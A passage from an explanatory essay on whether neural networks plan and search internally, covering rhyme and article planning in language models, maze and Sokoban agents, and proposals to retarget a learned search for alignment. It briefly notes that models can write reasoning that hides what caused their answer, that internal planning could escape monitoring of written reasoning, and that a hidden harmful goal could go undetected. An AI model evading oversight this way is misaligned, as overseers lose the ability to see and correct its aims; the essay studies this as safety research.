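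The paper's example of the difference is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This is only forward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

The choice between "a" and "an" is a simple test of both conditions. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" only if the next word will be one like "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. All five usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

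The researchers located features for the planned word with a method similar to that of Lindsey and colleagues. Setting these features to zero made models less likely to write "an" where they had correctly done so. Multiplying them by five made models more likely to write "an" where they had wrongly written "a", while strengthening random features didn't help. The edits hardly affected cases where "a" was correct, perhaps because a model can write the more common article without planning the next word.

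A feature for "accountant" might be similar to the direction that makes "an" more likely. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features while they edited the planned word. The effect became much weaker, so the planned word seems to work partly through other features that select the article. Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but that is less plausible for their second task, in which the number of dogs drops from five to one and the model has to write "is" before "1". Smaller models could work out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

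This is good evidence of look-ahead over a word or two, but the task doesn't involve choosing between plans, because the definition already determines which word is coming.

Nainani and colleagues applied their two conditions, described at the start, to 60 short Python problems that Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, could solve. One program had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. When the model was about to write the variable name "digits", a feature for the later word "sort" was already active. Suppressing that feature made the model begin with "max_num =" instead, and the resulting program failed its tests.

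Some of their other cases are less convincing. One program used the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and the earliest feature that met their conditions for the "2" was in the first layer, on the word "find" near the start of the prompt. The model had barely begun to process the problem by then, so it is hard to see how it could already have chosen the formula. Suppressing the feature did make the model use a different, incorrect formula, but damaging its reading of the question might do the same.

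Nainani and colleagues found that the model switched between planning and improvising within the same program, sometimes from one token to the next. The version that had not been trained to follow requests also planned, but did worse on the problems that involved planning. This later training, called instruction tuning, therefore seems to improve an ability the model already has.

### Do other models plan their rhymes?

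Researchers have tried to replicate the rhyme experiment more than any other, with differing results. Given the same line about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nainani and colleagues found no feature that met both of their conditions. Features for "habit" affected the output only just before the model wrote the word, when cues about sound and compulsion ("had to grab") combined to produce it.

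Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and called planning a universal mechanism. They collected lines in ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ick" or "-ain", and calculated the average activations *m* at the end of lines in each family. To move a model from family 1 to family 2, they added

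*s* = 1.5 × (*m*₂ − *m*₁)

to the activations at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally managed the original one.

The researchers also tested whether the earlier words of the second line led up to its rhyme. After a line ending in "brick", a model steered towards "-ain" preferred "And stood for years, enduring sun and rain" to an ending with "every trick". The researchers removed the first line and the final word, then let the model complete the second line. If the model still follows "enduring sun and" with "rain" when there is no first line to rhyme with, the earlier words have helped to set up the ending. Models produced words in the intended rhyme family more often than chance, and lines written under steering gave similar results.

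Steering on the first line's last word worked in every model, usually in the early layers. But changing the early activations of a word like "brick" is much like changing the word in the prompt, so a model that retrieved the rhyme only at the end of the second line would respond the same way. An effect from steering on the line break is better evidence that the model has moved the rhyme to another token for later use. This effect was pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

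In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined this difference directly in 14 models from three families. They replaced the activations at one token with those from a prompt whose first line ended in a different rhyme, such as "fear" instead of "fright", then counted how often the second line followed the new rhyme. For the figures below, they replaced the activations in every layer at once.

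| Model | New rhyme after changing the last word | New rhyme after changing the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Linear probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each of the three families, and the signal generally grew stronger with size. But only Gemma 3 27B used the information there. The others still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, so anyone relying on probes alone would have wrongly concluded that all three of the largest models had planned at the line break.

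In Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme moves to the line break at around layer 30. Changing any single attention head had no measurable effect, but changing five together produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the effect of changing all the activations at the line break in the best single layer. Changing random sets of heads never produced the new rhyme. The main weakness is that Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at the best layer varied from 40% to 90% across pairs. The published prompts also supply the opening words of the second line, and Ma and Rui scored only the rhyme. The experiment therefore tests forward planning but provides little evidence about whether the model builds the line around its ending.

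Hanna and Ameisen tested backward planning in couplets and found no strong sign of it. They weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another, which made Qwen-3 14B produce the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. They then removed the last word of each new line and asked the steered model to finish it. The model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme from these lines than from the lines it had written without steering. Steering had therefore changed the earlier words in the line without making them lead any better to the new rhyme.

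Their account of how the model rhymes explains why. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the end of a line of verse become active. These features cause the model to attend to the end of the first line and copy its sound features forward. On this account, the model writes most of the second line without the rhyme constraining it, and begins to work on the rhyme only near the end.

These findings are easier to reconcile if the planning covers a phrase rather than a whole line. Maar and colleagues found that two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B carry the rhyme forward and mostly affect the output near the end of the line. In their example, the steered and unsteered versions differ only in the last few words. A test that removes only the final word would detect planning whether it covered "sun and rain" or the entire line. Hanna and Ameisen also found a few features in Qwen-3 14B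 that represent a particular coming word and can produce short phrases such as "in the night". When they used such features to steer the model in stories, few of the outputs contained the word, made sense and also adapted the words before it.

Claude 3.5 Haiku may plan further ahead than these open models. But the evidence consists of a few detailed cases, and because outsiders can't inspect the model, nobody has applied the later, more systematic tests to it.

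### Size, distance and alternatives

Planning tends to increase with model size within a family, but size doesn't guarantee it. Llama 3.1 70B is more than twice as large as Gemma 3 27B, yet it showed almost no effect at the line break. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned versions scored higher than their base models, so the kind of training also matters.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training may do little to encourage planning because the training text corrects the model's mistakes. If a model fails to predict "an", the text supplies the word anyway, and the model can then predict "accountant" without having prepared for it. In reinforcement learning on its own output, a model has to continue from its mistakes, so this kind of training might produce more planning. That would matter for current reasoning models, but none of these experiments tests whether it happens.

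How far ahead the activations carry information also depends on the task. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict later tokens in general text, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a guess based on how common each token is. In couplets, the rhyme was also about eight tokens away on average, but probes at the line break could often predict it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast in models trained on artificial tasks. It compressed the activations into short codes and measured how much information the codes held about later tokens. On a grammar task, the codes mostly held information about the next few tokens, while on a path-finding task they also held a good deal about more distant ones. Like the probe results, these measurements don't show that the model uses the information.

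In Xu and colleagues' path-finding experiments, the more recent GPT-5.4 found some paths longer than most plans seen in ordinary writing. A task that requires a model to look ahead may reveal more about planning than a poem it can improvise.

There is much less evidence that a language model compares alternatives. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the line break, and suppressing one led the model to use the other. But, as with Leela's candidate moves, this could happen even if the model scored each word separately. The two words may also have been active only because both rhyme with "grab it". Nobody has found an estimate inside the model of how good a line each word would allow, so experimenters have no such estimate to change.

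Taufeeque and colleagues traced the competition between routes, and part of a transition model, in the weights of a network that plays Sokoban. No study of rhyming has found the equivalent in a language model, which would be a mechanism for predicting how a sentence would continue after each possible next word.

### Reasoning in writing

If a language model writes down several options, scores them and chooses the one with the highest score, the text describes a search. A user can ask for this, for example by requesting ten names for a shop, a score for each and a final choice. The user can change what the scores measure by changing the instructions, so the procedure can serve many goals.

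The written text is part of the search only if it helps determine the answer. The model might be set to choose one name from the start and write scores that justify it. An experimenter can test this by changing a score in the text and letting the model continue, much like raising a square's score while A* is running. If the model's choice changes to match the altered score, the written comparison helps determine the answer.

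We can judge from the text whether an exploration is systematic. In the small maze, a model searching systematically would record each square it reached, avoid exploring the same square twice, and return to an untried square when a route failed. A model could write "let me try another way" without doing any of these things. It could also find the goal by luck, so a correct final answer alone wouldn't show that the search was systematic.

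Training a model to write out its search doesn't guarantee that it learns to search well. Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers to do this, and the models still had trouble with larger graphs. Maar and colleagues cite several studies from 2023 to 2025 that found language models' written plans unreliable, but these results don't establish how well the reasoning models of late 2026 search.

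The evidence is clearer that models' explanations can differ from their computation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked for its method, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It wrote this explanation after the answer, however. Reasoning written before an answer is different, because the model can read and use it.

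Even the reasoning a model writes out may be misleading. Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote reasoning to justify those answers. Chen and colleagues (2025) reported similar behaviour in newer reasoning models. Maar and colleagues take this as a sign of planning, since the model must be considering the suggested answer before it writes the justification.

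That is a reasonable interpretation when the bias affects the answer before the reasoning begins. But if the prompt contains the suggested answer, the model can look back at it when needed, as most models in Ma and Rui's experiment looked back at the last word of the first line. These results show that written reasoning can leave out what caused the answer, but not that the model stored a plan.

A model can also do useful computation while it writes text with no useful content. In experiments on multiplication, Wu and colleagues found signs that training can teach a model to use meaningless filler tokens this way. The tokens give the model additional forward passes, and it can use the results when it computes later tokens.

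In continuous reasoning, a model feeds its activations back into the first layer instead of a written token. This gives it more serial steps, as written reasoning does, but leaves no text to read or edit. The activations also needn't correspond to one word, so they could in principle represent several options at once. Detecting search would again require probes and interventions, with many more steps to examine.

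Whether a model plans internally or in writing matters for safety because developers partly rely on reading its reasoning to notice if it is working towards a hidden goal. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model able to plan without writing anything down could avoid this monitoring. They saw little planning complex enough to do so in Qwen-3.

### How the four claims stand

There is good evidence that language models' activations often contain information about words the models have not yet written, although much of this information may be there because it helps the model produce the current word.

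Researchers have also shown, in particular cases, that models use a planned word to choose the words before it. Models use an upcoming noun to choose its article, Gemma 3 27B uses a rhyme stored at the line break, and Claude 3.5 Haiku used a stored word to shape at least some of its lines. Most of these plans cover a few words, and the line-break test was negative for the largest open model tested for rhymes.

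Two candidate words can be active at the same time in a language model's hidden computation, but no experiment has shown that the model evaluates where each would lead. A model's written reasoning often does compare options this way, though whether the comparison determines the answer has to be tested in each case.

The fourth claim has even less support. Changing the planned word can change the end of a line, but that is a very narrow range of goals. Maar and colleagues found that rhyming and answering questions rely on different attention heads, and Hanna and Ameisen describe the planning abilities they found as piecemeal. We would expect both findings if training had produced separate mechanisms for common tasks. They are evidence against a single general-purpose search in the models studied, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters, but the question remains open for current frontier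 models.

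## Testing whether a search can be given a different goal

General-purpose search can take any of a broad range of goals and return a plan for achieving it, so the most direct test is to change the goal. If one part of a network holds the goal and another does the searching, replacing the goal in the first part should make the network pursue the new goal about as competently as the old one.

An experimenter can change the goal through the network's input, by moving the target in a maze or rewriting a prompt. If the network then pursues the new goal, it can serve several goals, but it might use a separate mechanism for each. Changing the goal inside the network while keeping the input the same gives better evidence that a single part of the network sets the goal.

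### How to run the test

One test could use a network that solves the small maze, where a piece starts on B1, walls fill B2 and C2, and the goal is D3.

1. Choose a new goal that needs different moves and that a simple rule would miss, such as B3.
2. Run the network on pairs of mazes that differ only in the position of the goal, and find the activations that follow it.
3. Record those activations in mazes with other walls and the goal on B3, so that they can't contain the route for this maze.
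4. Write them into the network while it processes the original maze, and change nothing else.
5. Let the network play to the end, and compare its moves with those it makes when the goal really is on B3.
6. Repeat with other walls, other starting squares and, above all, goals that never appeared in training.

If the edit works, the piece moves left, down, down, right. The piece could also take this path for less interesting reasons, and the experiment needs a control for each.

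| Other explanation | Control | Result if the goal has changed |
|---|---|---|
| The edit forces one move | make the same edit from other squares | down from A1, right from A3, left from C3 |
| The edit inserts a fixed route | add a wall on A2 | the piece goes round by the right |
| Any disturbance has this effect | make a random edit of the same size | the piece still goes to D3 |
| The edit damages the network | write in D3, the goal it already has | nothing changes |
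| B3 is only a stop on the way | let the network continue after it arrives | the piece stays on B3 |

An edit that only forced "left" would move the piece to A1 and keep it against the edge. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues did much more than force a move, but they changed only the route, not the destination.

A network can follow an edited goal without searching. Given an edited goal, the column-then-row rule could reach A3, and the table with 90 entries could reach even B3. The test therefore needs either a very wide range of problems or separate evidence that the network compares options.

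A failed edit is also ambiguous. The network may hold the goal in several places, some of which the edit missed. It may also run a search like A* with D3 fixed in its weights, which leaves no activation to change.

### "Just retarget the search"

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) turned this idea into a proposal for making AI systems safe, which he called "Just Retarget the Search". It rests on two assumptions. The first is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that different learners settle on similar concepts. If this holds, an AI would have an internal concept for something its developers want it to aim at, such as human values or what the user intends. The second is that training produces a general-purpose, retargetable search, as Hubinger and colleagues' arguments suggest it might.

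Developers would then find the concept and the search, and make the concept the search's goal by rewiring the search or setting its input. For example, an agent that had learned to seek red things could be made to seek doors. Wentworth argues that this would completely remove the inner alignment problem, which is that a trained network may pursue a different objective from the one its developers rewarded.

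Developers would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects developers would have to write the target in the AI's own concepts, not just find it ready-made, and retarget the search repeatedly during training, while the search is still partly formed.

*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024) points out that developers would need to know both which goal they want and how the agent encodes it. The project focused on a more basic step, finding the part that sets the search's goal.

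Wentworth suggests that a system without a retargetable search may be less dangerous. This holds only if dangerous capabilities require such a search, and Demski's point about powerful controllers is a reason to doubt that they do.

### Where the work gets done

In the comments on Wentworth's post, Rohin Shah of DeepMind agreed that the proposal was a useful baseline but thought that the systems we care about probably won't contain retargetable search. He argued that search is inefficient. A model can't consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans with only 10¹⁵ operations. It might consider ten plans, or even a million, and choose the best, but most of the work would then be proposing those plans.

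Picking one plan out of 10¹⁰⁰ takes about 332 bits of optimization, and picking one out of a million takes about 20. A system that finds a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ plan while comparing only a million must get the other 312 bits from the process that proposes the plans. If that process has learned to suggest plans for the old goal, changing the final comparison will only select the best of a million plans unsuited to the new goal.

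Wentworth objected that search needn't mean guessing and checking, and gave A* as an example. Shah replied that with A* one would have to change the heuristic as well as the goal, and that good heuristics are very specific to both the setting and the goal.

In the maze, suppose A* now stops at B3 but its distance estimate still points to D3. It continues through C1, D1, D2 and D3, which all score 4, before turning to A1, which scores 6. It still returns the shortest route to B3, but only after continuing from at least seven of the eight other open squares. If the estimate also pointed to B3, it would continue from at most four. The extra work is trivial here but could make the search impractical in a large problem.

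Wentworth's answer was problem relaxation, which gives a distance estimate for the maze that works between any two squares, so changing the goal also updates the estimate. The disagreement is then about whether a learned heuristic takes the goal as an input or has one goal built in. Shah asked why training wouldn't build the goal in if the system only ever has one. His objection seems right to me as a default expectation for such a system, because a goal-specific heuristic is usually faster.

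Wentworth, however, had in mind a system that keeps choosing subgoals and passing them to a search routine. Shah then wondered what exactly developers would replace. If they could replace the part that chooses subgoals with a fixed concept of human values without badly impairing the system, why hadn't training already put a fixed concept of reward there?

Wentworth replied that choosing subgoals is largely part of the search, because a search can call itself on smaller problems. Developers would need to change only the outermost call. In the maze, the call "reach D3" might first call "reach D2". If we change the outermost goal to B3, the search will call "reach A2" by itself. If we change only the inner call to "reach A2", the piece goes to A2 and then continues to D3, so the test has to continue after the piece reaches A2.

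Shah accepted that a network could learn this design and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. But he expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing a minor part.

They also disagreed about retargeting people. Wentworth thought that someone with full access to a human brain could retarget its search, though the result would be quite different from a normal human. His evidence was a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Shah expected that retargeting a person wouldn't be easy. The colleague's job shows that people can pursue many goals given to them by others, but not that one part of the brain holds the goal.

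### A chess engine with a new aim

Another commenter illustrated the objection about heuristics with Stockfish, a leading chess engine. Suppose we want it to have as many pawns as possible after 40 moves, instead of winning. Maximising the largest number of pawns it ever has would be trivial, because each player starts with eight and can't gain any.

| Part of the engine | What it does when the aim is to win | What happens under the new aim |
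|---|---|---|
| Move generator | lists the legal moves | still works |
| Tree search | looks through moves and replies | still works |
| Evaluation | estimates who is winning | misleads, for instance by favouring the promotion of a pawn to a queen |
| Move ordering | guesses which moves to examine first | often guesses badly |
| Endgame tables | give the result of positions with few pieces | useless until someone recomputes them |

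Losing the move ordering alone can greatly increase the computation a search needs. With 30 legal moves each time, looking four moves ahead for each side means about 6.6 × 10¹¹ lines of play. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard method that skips lines that can't affect the choice, reduces this to about 1.6 million if the search always examines the best move first. With a poor order it saves far less. The commenter similarly expected heuristics to multiply the speed of a search, so that a general algorithm couldn't match a specialised one. Finding equally good heuristics for pawns would probably need a separate learning process.

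This argument is stronger against the safety proposal than against the existence of general-purpose search. If we replaced Stockfish's evaluation with a count of pawns, the engine would competently pursue the new goal by avoiding the loss of pawns over the next few moves. But it would play much worse than an engine built for that goal. One defender of the proposal thought this would be good enough, as long as developers could retarget all the relevant systems. The critic thought efficiency would matter even under moderate competition.

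Experimenters should therefore expect an edited network to do somewhat worse on its new goal, even if its search is general. They can allow for this by including easy problems and giving the network extra time. If performance recovers with more time, the network probably lacks suitable heuristics but can still search.

### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues carried out much of this test on a 3.5-million-parameter network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to find cheese in mazes, always placing the cheese in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

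Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. Predictions based on three distances were right 82.4% of the time. One was the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, which improved the predictions even after accounting for the number of steps. An optimal route-finder would generally use only the number of steps, so the network's choice of goal seems to depend partly on the straight-line distance to the cheese.

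The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid. The researchers found 11 that were active at the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activations in these channels with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the other maze had its cheese in the same place, the move changed in 11%. If the channels carried only the position of the cheese, this second percentage should have been close to zero.

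A control with 11 randomly chosen channels gives some further support. The researchers measured the average change in the probabilities of all moves across 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese had moved, but the difference was small. Mini and colleagues call the results somewhat weaker than their hypothesis would predict.

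They then set a single activation, out of 32,768 in that layer, to +5.5. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this effect, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route to that square. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

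If each move along a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the agent would complete the route without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time, and with 0.695 only 2.6%, though it could still reach the square after some wrong moves. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find. The edits worked less well for squares far from the path to the top right corner, which suggests that the old goal still had some influence.

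The experiment shows that particular activations help determine where the agent goes, and that changing them can send it elsewhere. It doesn't show that the agent searches, because nobody traced how the rest of the network turns a location into moves. The mazes also have no loops, so there is only one direct route to any square. A good set of heuristics for choosing corridors might account for the results.

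The range of goals was also narrow. Each new goal amounted to reaching cheese at a different location, which the network could already do when real cheese was there. In another experiment, subtracting the vector for cheese usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so these edits may change the network's representation of its surroundings more than its goal.

### A larger board with the same goal

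One Sokoban experiment got a network to solve a larger level without changing its goal, though the result is easy to mistake for a change of goal. Taufeeque and colleagues gave a network trained only on 10 × 10 boards a 40 × 40 level. Its plan faded after 10 to 15 squares, and the network failed. When they multiplied the kernels that update and maintain its memory by a constant, the network solved the level. The constant is 1.4 in the main text of their paper, but according to the appendix, 1.2 solved the level and 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop.

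A simplified calculation shows why such a small change can matter. Suppose a path keeps 90% of its strength (an invented figure) each time it extends by a square. It has 21% left after 15 squares and 1.5% after 40. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the 90% to 108%, so the path no longer fades. A larger factor strengthens wrong paths too, which may be why the network could no longer backtrack.

The edit changed how far the network could plan, but the task was still to push boxes onto targets, so the result would be the same even if that goal were built into every part of the network. A closer analogue of the cheese experiment would be to activate the target channels on an empty square and see whether the agent pushes a box there. Getting the agent to keep boxes away from targets would be a harder test, because the network's backward paths start at the targets.

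### Agents with several possible goals

*Searching for Goals* (2025) describes retargeting as infeasible in Sokoban and uses Craftax instead, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent, a transformer with about five million parameters, must gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. Linear probes predicted its likely goals accurately, but so did probes given only the game's description of the scene. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

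The comparison between probes couldn't have revealed much, because the scene and the agent's inventory usually make the next step clear. Even an agent with an explicit internal goal might have produced the same scores. The failed edits are more informative, though they tested only the directions these probes found.

Changing weights worked better. The experimenter trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, and then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough to make it do as well as the retrained copy. But the extra training had already taught the behaviour, so the new weights might strengthen a reflex, such as attacking any cow nearby, rather than change a goal setting. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, another account of the same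 work, takes this view and reports no success in finding goal-directed reasoning that could be retargeted. Each goal also needed its own set of weights, so the method offers no clear way to give the agent an arbitrary goal.

A better experiment would pair the same scene with different goals, so that the scene can't reveal the goal. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, did this with OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model that turns a camera image and an instruction into robot movements. In their simulator, ten tasks share one scene, and only the instruction specifies the task. They tried to make the robot carry out a different task without changing the instruction.

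| Edit | Layer | Attempts redirected |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed vector added at the instruction's words | 8 | 12 of 18 |
| Fixed vectors, or patches made once before the movements | 12 to 20 | 0 of 158 |
| A patch at every step of producing the movements | 16 | 7 of 18 |
| A patch at every step of producing the movements | 24 | 15 of 18 |

The model writes each movement as a series of tokens, one for each dimension. A single patch at the end of the prompt in layer 16 moved the first dimension 95% of the way to its value for the other task, but moved the next five at most 4% of the way. The model could still attend to the original instruction when generating the later tokens. An experimenter who tried only layers 12 to 20 might have wrongly concluded that the model had no goal to edit.

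The success at layer 8 is better evidence of a changed goal than the higher score at layer 24. The fixed vector used at layer 8 came from other episodes, so it couldn't contain the movements needed in the current one. The patches at layer 24 came from running the model on the same image with the other instruction, which is close to copying the movements.

Even so, the model may only be switching between learned skills. All the new goals were tasks from its training. When told not to do a task, the robot did it anyway in 95 of 120 attempts. In 5 of 24 attempts with new combinations of object and place, it did a similar task from training instead, such as putting the bowl on the stove when the object in the instruction was the cream cheese. A system that planned for whatever goal it received shouldn't make these mistakes, unless it misread the instruction.

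A language model's goal is easy to change from outside. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate grids described in text. Swapping the start and the goal did not significantly change its performance. But the model reasons in writing before each move, so any search may take place partly in that writing.

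The model also moved towards objects that only looked like goals. When the experimenters added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the model's mistaken moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. Experimenters who edit a goal inside a model should similarly check whether the model still moves towards the old goal, even in runs where it reaches the new one.

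Experimenters could run a stronger test than editing a planned rhyme or noun by keeping one map and varying the task widely, such as reaching the key, finishing as far as possible from the door, or visiting every corner. They would look for one representation that sets the task in all these cases, then edit it to specify a task they hadn't used to find it. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on a language model.

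## Goals and knowledge that are implicit or computed on demand

The goal-editing experiments all depended on finding activations that represent a goal. But a system can behave as if it had a goal or knew a fact without containing a representation of either. In a well-known example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the designer of one chess program complained about a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This description helped predict the program's play, because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet according to Dennett, nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

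### Five ways to bring out the queen

*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes what could be happening inside such a program. The table lists four possibilities from the paper and adds the simplest possibility, a stored goal.

| How the program works | When it represents the goal of bringing out the queen |
|---|---|
| It keeps the goal in its memory | always |
| In certain circumstances, a rule creates the goal of bringing out the most valuable piece | only in those circumstances |
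| It considers the queen last, but finds nearly every other opening move too weak | never |
| Its opponents' replies force the queen out | never |
| It carries out the instruction "if it is early in the game, bring out the queen" | never |

The rule about the most valuable piece usually applies early in the game, when that piece is the queen. Cummins thinks it all too likely that Dennett's program worked this way, but he sets the case aside as boring because the program represents the goal at some point.

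One chess program considers moves for its least valuable pieces first and its queen last, going on to the next piece only if no move so far scores well enough. It scores aggressive moves highly, which suits the middle of the game. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program gets as far as the queen and moves it much too early. This tendency comes from the piece order and the scoring together and isn't written into either one.

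In the case where opponents force the queen out, the program has poor tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins compares this with directions to his house that rely on counting turns and houses. Nobody could work out where the house is without following the directions through the streets or on a map.

The last program executes an instruction about the queen, but the instruction doesn't count as knowledge. For Cummins, knowledge must be available as a premise in reasoning and open to revision in light of evidence. The program's record of the pieces' positions could meet those conditions, but its instruction about the queen is more like a rubber band's tendency to stretch when pulled.

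All five programs might play the same openings, but they would differ in other situations. After a queen trade, the rule about the most valuable piece could bring out a rook, while the instruction about the queen would have no effect. Against weak opponents, the program with poor tactics might leave its queen on its starting square.

### Explicit, implicit and lazy

Information is explicit when an identifiable part of the system represents it, as the stored coordinate of D3 does in A*. It is implicit when it shapes behaviour although no separate part of the system represents it. It is lazy if the system computes it only when an input requires it, rather than storing it in advance. For example, a calculator does not store the product of 1,234 and 5,678, but computes 7,006,652 when someone enters the multiplication. The term "lazy" comes from programming, where lazy evaluation means calculating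 a value only when it is needed.

Kirsh (1990) argued in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* that common intuitions about the boundary between explicit and implicit information are inconsistent. He proposed that information is explicit if the system can access it in a constant number of steps. The goal is explicit in A* by this test, because A* reads it from one place in memory, however large the maze. It is implicit in the lookup table for D3, because we have to follow the moves until they stop to find the goal square, and this takes longer in a larger maze. One objection is that the test is too strict, because almost no sentence of ordinary language would pass it.

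The test is also awkward to apply to a transformer, because each forward pass takes a fixed number of steps. It may be more useful to ask how much more computation a piece of information needs before the next layers can use it. Checking whether a linear probe can read the information gives a rough measure of this.

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) uses the work of the philosopher Martin Davies to describe tacit knowledge, which lies between stating a rule explicitly, as a database might, and merely behaving in line with it. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule when some structure inside it causes and explains its conformity to the rule without stating the rule. The kernels that extend routes in the Sokoban network are a good candidate, because they use the same weights everywhere on the board to apply the fact that a pushed box moves one square, whereas a lookup table would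 need a separate entry for each square.

*Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a language model's explicit and implicit knowledge by how outsiders can extract it. Explicit knowledge is what people can get quickly and reliably by sampling the model's answers to well-chosen prompts. Implicit knowledge is whatever any algorithm could extract from the probabilities the model gives to text. For instance, multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens gives the model's probability for the whole sentence, but the model generally couldn't report that number if asked. This definition of implicit knowledge is very broad because the extracting algorithm may do most of the computation, which is also a problem with powerful probes.

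### Looking at the wrong moment

Suppose a network has learned the rule about bringing out the most valuable piece. The rule is always in its weights, but the goal appears in its activations only in the right circumstances. If those arise in one position out of 1,000, a researcher who records 500 random positions has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of never seeing the goal. Recording 3,000 positions reduces this to 5%, but yields only about three examples, far too few to train a probe. If the circumstances never arise in the researcher's data, recording more of it will not help. For this reason, a harmful goal that appeared only in unusual situations would be hard to find.

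Subgoals are a more ordinary case. In the kind of search Wentworth had in mind, the call "reach B3" might produce the call "reach A2". That subgoal would exist only in mazes where the route passes through A2, and only while the search was working on that part of the route. A probe trained on activations from the end of the search could easily miss it.

Knowledge of the world can also be computed on demand. A* has a transition function that covers the entire maze, but it applies the function only where the search goes. When the goal is D3, it never computes which squares follow A1, because the search never continues from A1. Someone who recorded its activity only with this goal might conclude that it had no information about the left side of the maze. Moving the goal to B3 would reveal that information.

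An experimenter can make a lazy representation explicit by supplying the right input, so lazy representations are easier to find than implicit ones, which never become explicit.

### A preference for short routes

The Sokoban network has at least one implicit goal. It usually chooses short routes, although Taufeeque and colleagues found no stored value for a route's length in its path channels. The preference comes from the way routes grow from both ends. If each end grows by one square per round, a route of seven squares is complete after four rounds and one of 13 squares after seven. The network usually chooses the shorter route because that route connects first and then suppresses the others. Breadth-first search similarly finds shortest routes without comparing the lengths of finished routes, because it explores nearer squares first.

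In ordinary levels, "take the shortest route" and "take the first route to connect" nearly always lead to the same choice. To separate them, the researchers built a level with a 13-step route and a seven-step route, and wrote both into the network's starting memory with two squares missing from each. Both routes reached the target, and the network chose the longer one because its last squares were in a straight line and the straight kernels gave it a stronger activation. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, the network chose the short one.

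This result comes from a single handmade level, and the network started from a memory it would probably never have had in normal play. But the result is what the researchers had predicted from their account of how routes form. It also shows that the network's preference differs slightly from its training reward, which depends on the number of moves and not on how soon the network completes a plan. The researchers describe this difference as benign.

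A probe could probably still find the length of a route, because it would only have to count the active squares. Taufeeque and colleagues think that the part of the network that estimates future reward does something like this. If so, the network computes length to estimate reward but doesn't use it to choose a route, so editing the estimate presumably wouldn't change the choice. There is also no number that an experimenter could reverse to make the network prefer long routes. They would have to change how routes grow or compete, which could easily damage the planning too.

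### One behaviour, many goals

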